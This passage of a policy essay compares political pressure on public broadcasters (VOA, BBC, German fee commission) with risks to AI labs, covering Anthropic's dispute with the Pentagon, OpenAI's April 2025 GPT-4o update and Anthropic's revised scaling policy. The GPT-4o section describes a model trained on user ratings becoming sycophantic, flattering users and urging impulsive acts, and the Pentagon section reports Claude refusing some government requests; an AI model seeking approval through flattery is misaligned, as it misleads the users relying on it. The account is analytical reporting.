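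The ruling protected the director's post, but by then little of VOA was still operating. Before the shutdown, VOA broadcast in 49 languages and reached about 360 million people a week. By October 2026 it was broadcasting in eight, none of them English, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by Save VOA, a group that campaigns for the broadcaster's return. State Department inspectors reported in September that the agency could not show it had properly weighed the costs and benefits of the cuts.

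Judges had tried to stop the shutdown much earlier, but in May 2025 the appeals court let the administration withhold money from the agency's partner networks while it appealed. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, warning that the networks would "no longer exist in any meaningful form" by the time the cases ended (Bloomberg Government, *Split DC Circuit Blocks Court Orders Pausing Global Media Cuts*, 2025). On March 17, 2026, Judge Royce Lamberth ruled the shutdown unlawful and ordered about 1,000 employees back to work. Two weeks later the appeals court paused the return-to-work part of his order. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress had funded VOA and its staff were being paid, but the administration had told them not to come to work.

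In September, Lamberth was still asking how much the agency had spent of the $653 million Congress had appropriated for it in fiscal year 2026. On November 30, journalists and unions told him that the agency had not sufficiently revived VOA, according to Brill's *Reporters, Unions Want USAGM To Explain VOA Revival Plan* (2026).

Four VOA journalists allege that the administration also controls what the remaining services report. Their lawsuit, filed in March 2026, claims that broadcasts into Iran about the war there omitted the death toll from American air strikes, and that an official Lake appointed must approve every guest (Bauder, 2026, *Voice of America journalists allege Trump is making news outlet a propaganda*). No court has ruled on these claims. Lake had told Congress the year before that officials "should be able to have control over what kind of content goes out". The agency replied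 that VOA's charter requires it to present US policies clearly as well as to report accurately. This is a fair reading of the charter, but it would not justify omitting the deaths.

### The BBC's charter and licence fee

The BBC's constitution is a royal charter that guarantees its independence and sets out its purposes, but the BBC has no American-style law against government control. The monarch grants the charter on ministers' advice for about ten years at a time, and a separate agreement with the government adds details. The current charter expires at the end of 2027, and the BBC has no legal right to exist beyond that date. About once a decade, its managers must therefore negotiate with the government that its journalists report on.

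The BBC gets most of its money from the licence fee, which every household that watches live television or uses the BBC's streaming service must pay. The fee was £180 a year in 2026. It brought in £3.84 billion in the latest financial year, 65% of the BBC's funding, according to informitv's *Plans for future funding of the BBC* (2026). Because the fee is separate from general taxation, the BBC does not compete with hospitals and schools in the annual budget. But ministers set the fee, usually for several years at a time.

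Governments have used licence fee settlements to make the BBC poorer without giving it orders about its programs. In October 2010, in talks that lasted days, ministers froze the fee for six years and made the BBC take over the cost of the World Service, its international arm. In 2015 they made it pay for free licences for people over 75, most of which it later withdrew. In January 2022 the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, announced a two-year freeze, during which inflation passed 11%.

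The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that the BBC's licence-fee income fell by 26% after inflation between 2016–17 and 2025–26, according to Lupa.cz's *Británie zvažuje televizní poplatky i pro diváky Netflixu*, another Czech report. Changing viewing habits explain part of this, as the number of households with a licence fell by 9%, from 25.7 million in 2017 to 23.3 million in March 2026. But the BBC also earns about 18% less per licensed household in real terms (0.74 ÷ 0.907 ≈ 0.82). Ministers' decisions on the fee and on free licences probably account for most of the drop per household.

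It is much harder to show that these decisions changed what the BBC broadcasts. A government can have honest reasons to hold down a compulsory charge, especially when household bills are rising. Still, BBC executives know that the government will decide the next settlement, and outsiders cannot count the stories they decided not to run.

Ministers also influence who runs the BBC by choosing the chair and four other members of its 14-member board. Richard Sharp, a former banker and Conservative donor, resigned as chair in 2023 after an official review found that he had failed to declare his part in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson, who was prime minister when Sharp got the job. In its *BBC Royal Charter Review*, the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee proposed ending political appointments to the board in October 2026.

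### The Hutton affair

The best-known confrontation between the BBC and a government began with a radio report in May 2003, two months after the invasion of Iraq. Andrew Gilligan, a BBC defence reporter, cited an unnamed source who accused the government of making its dossier on Iraqi weapons more dramatic. He also reported that the government probably knew the dossier was wrong to claim that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Tony Blair's government demanded an apology, and the BBC's governors, who then oversaw it, backed their reporter. In July, the press identified the source as David Kelly, a government weapons expert, and he was then found dead. The official inquiry concluded that he had taken his own life.

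Blair's government appointed Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the circumstances. In January 2004 he concluded that Gilligan's main accusation was unfounded and that the BBC's editorial checks were defective. He also criticized the governors for defending the report without examining it properly, and largely cleared the government. The BBC's chairman, Gavyn Davies, resigned the same day, and the director-general, Greg Dyke, left the next day after the governors declined to support him.

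Gilligan made a serious error in claiming that the government knew the 45-minute statement was wrong, which his notes did not clearly support. But his broader point held up better than Hutton's report suggested. In July 2004 a second official inquiry, under Lord Butler, found that the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining what kind of weapons it meant. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of such weapons.

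No minister dismissed Dyke or Davies, and both men had personal links to Blair's party. Officials used a real mistake by the BBC and an inquiry whose terms they had set to put the broadcaster under pressure its governors could not withstand. In March 2005 the government announced that a new body, the BBC Trust, would replace the governors under the next charter. A public AI lab that published a wrong test result about a model the government depended on could face a similar inquiry.

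### The crisis of 2025 and the new charter

In November 2025, BBC director-general Tim Davie and head of news Deborah Turness resigned over another editing mistake, after a memo describing it leaked. An episode of *Panorama*, the BBC's main current affairs program, had joined two parts of Trump's speech of January 6, 2021 that he delivered nearly an hour apart, which made him appear to call directly for violence. The memo, by Michael Prescott, a former outside adviser on editorial standards, also accused the BBC of wider bias. Trump sued for up to $10 billion, according to The Independent's *Government sets out plans to reform licence fee*.

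Some of the BBC's defenders blamed Robbie Gibb, a government-appointed board member who had been communications director to the Conservative prime minister Theresa May. Gibb told a parliamentary committee that talk of a political coup was nonsense. The edit was misleading whoever publicized it, so the resignations are at best mixed evidence of political control. The foreign lawsuit is a newer kind of pressure, in which a head of government used his own country's courts against another country's public broadcaster.

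The government opened its review of the charter in the middle of this crisis. In its December 2025 consultation paper, it considered strengthening the BBC's independence and making accuracy as important as impartiality in the BBC's mission. According to Advanced Television's *BBC* (2026), the BBC replied in March 2026 that its charter should no longer have a fixed end date, because that date threatens its right to exist. A permanent charter would remove one of the government's strongest means of influencing the BBC, but the public would also lose a regular occasion to ask whether the BBC still deserves its money.

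In November 2026 the Sunday Times reported that users of streaming services such as Netflix might have to pay the licence fee. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told Parliament that he had not made a decision and would not weaken the BBC. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, wants to abolish the fee. The government planned to publish its proposals before Christmas, so the next charter will probably take effect before the general election due by 2029. If Farage won, he could not rely on the charter expiring, but he could ask Parliament to change the fee.

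The BBC can appeal to an unusually large public. About 94% of British adults use it each month, according to *The BBC warns its funding model is no longer sustainable*, a report in Canada's Western Standard. Yet fewer than 80% of households pay for it, and the BBC plans to cut about 2,000 jobs to help save £500 million over three years.

### Germany's fee commission

Germany tries hardest to keep politicians from influencing how much money public broadcasters receive. After the Nazi government used radio for propaganda, the country's postwar founders gave responsibility for broadcasting to the states instead of the national government. A monthly household fee raises more than €8 billion a year for the regional broadcasters in the ARD network, the national television channel ZDF and the radio service Deutschlandradio.

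To set the fee, the broadcasters first report how much money they expect to need for a four-year period. An independent commission, known by its German initials KEF, then checks whether their plans fit their legal duties and use money economically. It has 16 experts, one named by each state, and may not judge the content of programs. The commission recommends a fee, which the 16 state premiers put into a treaty that all 16 state parliaments must approve.

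In 2020 KEF recommended raising the fee from €17.50 a month to €18.36, the first increase since 2009. Fifteen states approved the treaty to raise it, but the premier of Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state, withdrew his state's bill, so the treaty failed for the whole country. He withdrew it because his own Christian Democrats opposed the increase and could have defeated it only with the votes of the far-right AfD, which would probably have broken his coalition. Some opponents also complained about how the broadcasters portrayed eastern Germany.

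The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on July 20, 2021, that Saxony-Anhalt had violated the constitution's guarantee of broadcasting freedom by blocking an increase in the broadcasting fee. The court had held since 1994 that legislators may shape the broadcasting system through general laws but may not use the fee to influence programs. States may depart from KEF's figure only for reasons that others can check, such as an excessive burden on households. In 2021 the court added that under the existing rules all the states must agree to depart from it, so one state cannot block the increase alone. The court put the €18.36 fee into effect until the states agreed on a new treaty.

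In 2009 Christian Democrats on the administrative board of ZDF, a German public broadcaster, blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, against the wishes of the channel's director. In 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state may hold no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies.

German politicians can still resist a fee increase by doing nothing. KEF recommended €18.94 a month from January 2025, but the states did not approve it in time, and ARD and ZDF went back to the court while the fee stayed at €18.36. The system also weakens democratic control, because a voter who thinks €220 a year is too much has no single legislature to persuade. The guarantee that stops a party from punishing a broadcaster also makes it harder for a majority to decide that the broadcaster is too large.

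### Interference in 36 broadcasters

These three countries are rich and have unusual histories, so their experience may not show whether legal protection works elsewhere. *Explaining the de facto independence of public service broadcasters* (Hanretty, 2010) measures how independent 36 public broadcasters around the world were in law and in practice, and looks for what explains the difference.

Practical independence is hard to observe because politicians seldom record their phone calls to editors. Hanretty, in *Broad picture*, therefore used chief executive turnover as a proxy. If a broadcaster's head usually leaves when a new party takes office, the job is probably political. Suppose two broadcasters each had six heads in 30 years, but four of the changes at the first came within months of a change of government and none did at the second. Their heads would have the same average term, but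 the timing would make the first broadcaster look much less independent.

Hanretty found that legal protection explains a good deal of public broadcasters' independence in practice, once one accounts for the size of the news market. He found no significant effect from party-system polarization or the degree of party control over civil service appointments. The polarization result is encouraging for the United States, though the data end before 2010.

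*The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* (Hanretty, 2009) argues that the size of a country's news market affected how much politicians interfered with its public broadcaster. In countries with many newspapers and press agencies, broadcasters could hire experienced reporters and adopt the agencies' neutral style. News became more standardized, and politicians gained less from interfering with it. Broadcasters in smaller markets could not draw on that experience, and politicians intervened more. Hanretty supports this argument with histories of six European broadcasters, including the BBC and Italy's RAI.

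A sample of 36 cannot show whether stronger laws make politicians show restraint or whether politicians who already respect a free press write stronger laws. If the latter, the laws may get credit for the politicians' restraint. Turnover also does not detect directors who keep their jobs by obeying, or political control through funding. Patricia Harrison led CPB from 2005 until it closed, under four presidents, so by turnover it would have looked exceptionally independent until the year Congress took away all its money.

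### Statements that politicians dislike

A public safety lab would share the broadcasters' basic problem, because it would publish reports and run a model whose answers some officials would find wrong, biased or embarrassing. The model would be far more exposed to these complaints than a broadcaster is. One misleading edit started the BBC's crisis, whereas a model that answered 10 million political questions a day and gave a biased answer to one in 10,000 would produce 1,000 biased answers every day. Anyone, including a hostile official, could also question a public model until it gave a bad answer and then post the result.

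Hanretty's finding about markets suggests one possible defence. Private companies, universities and testing bodies increasingly use the same kinds of tests for dangerous abilities, and the more standardized these tests become, the harder it would be to dismiss a lab's result as political. Standard tests can't help much with a model's answers on abortion or immigration, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

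### A capability the state wants

The United States government lost little that it wanted when CPB closed. Frontier models, however, can find weaknesses in computer systems, analyse intelligence and speed up weapons research, so a hostile administration would be more likely to keep a lab and change its work than to close it. Voice of America is therefore the closer precedent. The services that survived its shutdown include Mandarin, Korean and Persian, the languages of countries that matter most to American foreign policy. If the journalists' allegations are true, officials kept the part of the broadcaster that was useful to them and took over its content.

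Being useful would give a lab some bargaining power. A government that needed the lab's models would hesitate to cut its computing budget, just as the US government kept funding Los Alamos after the war. But officials would value the work they had asked for, so most of the bargaining power would belong to staff willing to do it. A team studying whether models deceive their makers could lose its funding while the lab as a whole grew.

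The directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) could prevent misuse of their organization by dissolving it. A lab's directors could not prevent misuse so easily, because the lab's trained models and computers would still exist after it dissolved, and the government that had paid for them would probably claim them. The directors might remove the danger by deleting the models, but doing so might be a crime.

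### Far more money

A frontier lab would also cost more than any of these broadcasters receives from the public.

| Body | Public money a year | Who decides the amount | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPB, before the rescission | $535 million | Congress | Two years |
| Voice of America's parent agency, fiscal year 2026 | $653 million | Congress | One year |
| BBC, licence fee only | £3.84 billion | British ministers | Several years |
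| German public broadcasters | More than €8 billion | Expert commission, then 16 state parliaments | Four years |
| Proposed European AI lab | About €10–12 billion | Member countries | Three years in the plan |

A household fee could in theory pay for a European lab. Split among the EU's roughly 200 million households, €10–12 billion a year would be about €50–60 each. If Germany paid alone, the cost would be around €240–290 per household, more than its broadcasting fee. A second household charge would be harder still in Britain, where more than a fifth of households do not pay the existing one.

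Moderate budget cuts would give politicians more power over a frontier AI lab than over the BBC. A broadcaster can absorb a cut by closing a channel or showing more repeats. A lab that loses a quarter of its budget may have to delay training its next model, and if companies keep training theirs, the lab will soon be studying systems that are no longer at the frontier.

### No audience to defend it

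The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) funded more than 1,500 local stations, and many members of Congress had one in their district. Supporters campaigned and donated, but Congress still rescinded the funding, although by only three votes in each chamber. A government-funded AI lab with only one or two sites could not count on enough support in Congress to make the vote that close.

Voice of America had a huge audience, but its listeners were abroad and could not vote in American elections. The administration shut down most of the broadcaster in a day, without a vote in Congress. A safety lab would also have few voters to defend it, and in this respect it looks much more like Voice of America than the BBC. Its users would mostly be researchers, regulators and other developers, and the people it protected from accidents would not know it had done so.

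A government-funded lab could try to build public support by offering its model free to everyone. Millions of users would then notice if officials tampered with the answers or closed the service. But the lab would have to spend scarce computing power on serving them, and its managers would start to worry about what users liked. Every legislator who votes on the lab's budget would also be able to see the model's political answers.

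## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Politicians can put pressure on a private lab with paying customers as well as on a public lab with few voters behind it. Anthropic sells its Claude models to businesses and to the government. In early 2026 it refused a demand from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The administration responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work and from every firm that supplies the military. Two courts have since disagreed about whether this was unlawful retaliation.

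### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its ordinary one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would attack people without a human making the decision.

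In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The weapons argument was mostly a technical judgment of the kind a safety lab exists to make, but the surveillance argument was more political because it implied that the law permits too much.

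On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which at this stage affected other companies as well as Anthropic. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. Their emails stayed polite even as both sides aired their views in public.

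Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

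### The penalties

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The ban also covered their private work, so a company that supplied boots to the army could not have used Claude for its accounting.

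Agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day. The Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator dropped Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

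On March 3, Hegseth made the formal designations under two laws, a 2010 law meant to protect military systems from sabotage and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft, or "otherwise manipulate" |
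| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation struck down, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld two to one, September 25, 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction in place | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The measures affected far more than the Pentagon contract. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that the measures would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The $200 million agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would have been at least 20 times as large.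 Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit and had reason to pick a high figure, but most of the damage would clearly have come through other customers.

### The March injunction and the April refusal

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. Her injunction still allowed the Defense Department to stop buying Claude and to choose another supplier by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction.

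The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the 2018 law. On April 8, while the United States was at war with Iran, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and sped up the schedule because of it. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war.

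The order did not settle whether the designation was lawful, but it had a large practical effect because the designation stayed in force for the five and a half months before the court ruled. A company with less money might not have survived that long.

### The August ruling of retaliation

On August 27, Lin ruled without a trial for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by punishing it without fair process. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the 2010 law.

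In her court, a retaliation claim has three parts. The speaker must have engaged in protected speech, the government must have done something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and the speech must have been a substantial motive for the government's action. If the speaker proves all three, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly about it. Lin did not believe this, partly because of the government's file. The only explanation for the designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael had also raised the possibility that Anthropic could secretly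 disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later dropped its claim that the company could reach a model already installed on military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

Officials also didn't treat Anthropic like a saboteur. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin concluded that the administration had wanted to make a public example of the company and might well have made a deal with it afterwards.

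### The D.C. Circuit's September ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied mainly on the law's use of the word "manipulate". He held that training Claude to refuse some tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating the model's operation even when the supplier does it openly and for good reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions".

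Katsas also found practical grounds for concern, since Claude had refused some requests from government users and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. The department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

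Lin's findings suggest that this evidence is weak. The refusals she described occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another contractor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. But a military buyer may reasonably care about a small chance of refusal, since a failure in combat is much worse than a failure in an office.

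The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but it disagreed that the advocacy had caused the exclusion. In passages reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without being penalized for it. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when the company finally refused the clause.

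This timeline doesn't distinguish the two explanations well, because Anthropic's final refusal was also a public criticism of the government. A refusal to sign explains why the Defense Department would stop using Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop or why military suppliers could not use Claude for unrelated work. Lin ruled on those wider bans as well, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the narrower designation under the 2018 law. The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest, though the courts read the motives behind the same week's decisions very differently.

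Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the 2018 law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading left contractors to choose between agreeing to the defense secretary's demands and risking being labeled a national security threat. She did not rule on the free speech claim.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and on November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until it does, contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Defense Department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply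 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed only one court win to keep that restriction in place.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government has an argument based on democratic accountability that does not depend on Trump's insults. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress can limit what the military does, but Anthropic's managers are unelected. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that officials answerable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

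Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander could sensibly plan an operation around such a call. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier with different politics refused to let its model help defend an ally. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

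I find these arguments convincing as reasons for the department to buy from somebody else.

 

These arguments are much weaker as reasons to punish a supplier for refusing. Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose its vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. The "lawful" standard is also less independent than it sounds, because the officials who want to use a model are usually the first to judge whether the use is legal. Congress could settle the question by legislating limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would have far more democratic authority than a company's usage policy.

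### The June restrictions on new models

The government also used means other than defence contracts to limit commercial models. In June 2026 an export-control order took two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. That same month Trump signed the executive order that ruled out compulsory licences for new models, so officials could evidently hold back a model without a licensing system.

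Security may well explain these restrictions, since both companies' models had strong cyber abilities, so they should not be treated as further punishment for Anthropic. The limit on GPT-5.6 also affected a company that had made a deal with the Pentagon, which suggests that cooperating on military contracts did not earn an exemption. But Anthropic had just been called a national security risk, so it had less reason to trust the government's motives. The removal of the American testing center's director, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, must have added to its doubts.

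### What the other revenue bought

Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon because it had other customers. It lost a contract worth at most $100 million a year, but it continued to operate and publish under the same chief executive and could pay lawyers to fight in two courts at once. The dispute is the best evidence that commercial revenue protects a lab's ability to refuse government demands.

Revenue may not fully explain how Anthropic withstood the government's pressure. The government wanted Mythos, and a company with an ordinary model would probably have fared worse that spring. Revenue also does not make a lab want to refuse, as OpenAI's deal shows. Anthropic itself had given up most of its restrictions on military use before the public dispute began. It is hard to tell whether those concessions resulted from political or commercial pressure, because the official making the demand was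 also the customer.

The dispute is equally good evidence that private funding does not protect a lab from government pressure. A government can be a lab's customer, its regulator and the largest customer of the other companies that buy from it. Hegseth's ban was a serious threat mainly because so many companies sell to the military. A lab with many buyers may therefore depend on the government more than its own sales figures show. Anthropic's revenue gave it time, but much of its protection came from a court injunction that blocked the widest measures within a month.

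### The same demand to a lab with one funder

A public lab would have had fewer ways to refuse. The government would probably own the models, so it would not need the Defense Production Act to obtain them. Ministers could move the models to a military agency without consulting the lab's staff. The director could object, or resign as Rotblat did from Los Alamos, but could not offer to help the customer find another supplier.

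Courts would also offer a public lab less help. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require the department to continue a contract it considered a security risk, and a funder could make the same argument about a grant. Lin's reasoning would be harder for a public lab to use. When the government manages its own employees and contractors, judges give it more freedom and weigh its need for efficiency against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this weighing did not apply to Anthropic because the government had used its power over the whole economy, not just its power as a buyer, though she added that the company would have won even if it had applied. A minister who quietly cut a lab's budget or replaced its director would look much more like an ordinary manager and would be unlikely to leave evidence as useful as Hegseth's posts.

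The lab might never receive such a demand. The Pentagon had several companies willing to sell it models, so it would have had little reason to fight a civilian ministry for a research model that was no better. The risk would be greatest if the lab built the strongest model in the country.

A legislature could also ban particular military uses in the law that sets up a public lab, a protection Anthropic never had. To remove the ban, the Defense Department would have to ask legislators to change the law in public, rather than threaten a contractor. Without a ban, a director who wanted to refuse a demand would be relying on the goodwill of the people making it.

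## What product pressure does to commercial AI labs

Paying customers helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon, but the need for customers also affects what commercial labs build and when they release it. Much of the best evidence for this comes from the companies. OpenAI published a detailed account of a chatbot update that went wrong in 2025, and the Anthropic employee who rewrote the company's safety policy in 2026 described the pressures on its staff. Commercial pressure does not always seem to prevail, since OpenAI twice paused training and gave up a planned release in the second half of 2026.

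### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model more sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

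The fault came from training. OpenAI first trains a model on good example answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

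OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave the signals, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Training can therefore produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wants one.

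Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and staff used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. OpenAI put its users' approval ahead of its testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

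OpenAI staff watched the results for two days, then changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised that problems with a model's honesty or personality could block future launches, even when trial users liked the model.

OpenAI's account does not mention revenue, and much of the episode looks like an honest technical mistake. But a company that sells a chatbot has good reason to measure whether people like it, and OpenAI measured approval carefully without measuring sycophancy. It relied on those measurements to release the model despite its own experts' doubts, and the model's answers were clearly distorted as a result. Having millions of users within days also helped OpenAI correct the mistake. A public lab with a few thousand users might have taken longer to notice.

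### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need better filters and stronger protection against theft. If it could not build these safeguards in time, it would have to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

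Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but turned more demanding ones, such as security against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. The policy still provides for delaying models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, but only under one of two conditions. The first is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither condition is likely to hold when several companies are close together at the frontier.

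Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that it was high either. It had also hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some future safeguards were probably beyond any single company. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that the strongest level of protection against theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

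Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, which could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were still below the thresholds, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. He also wants companies to get the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", partly because he expects burdensome rules with small benefits to turn people against safety work.

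Karnofsky's testimony is strong evidence that commercial costs can bias a lab's assessment of its own models. The pledge was meant to make the company safer, but it increased this bias by raising the commercial cost of an unwelcome finding. Without the pledge, Anthropic's staff can report a high risk more freely, but such a report no longer obliges the company to stop.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and may lead other companies to weaken their own promises. Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, but it sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Even so, Williams and Freund are fairly positive about the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would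 pause, and a footnote in the old pledge let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They would rather a company admit its limits than retain a promise it will not honour, though they think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

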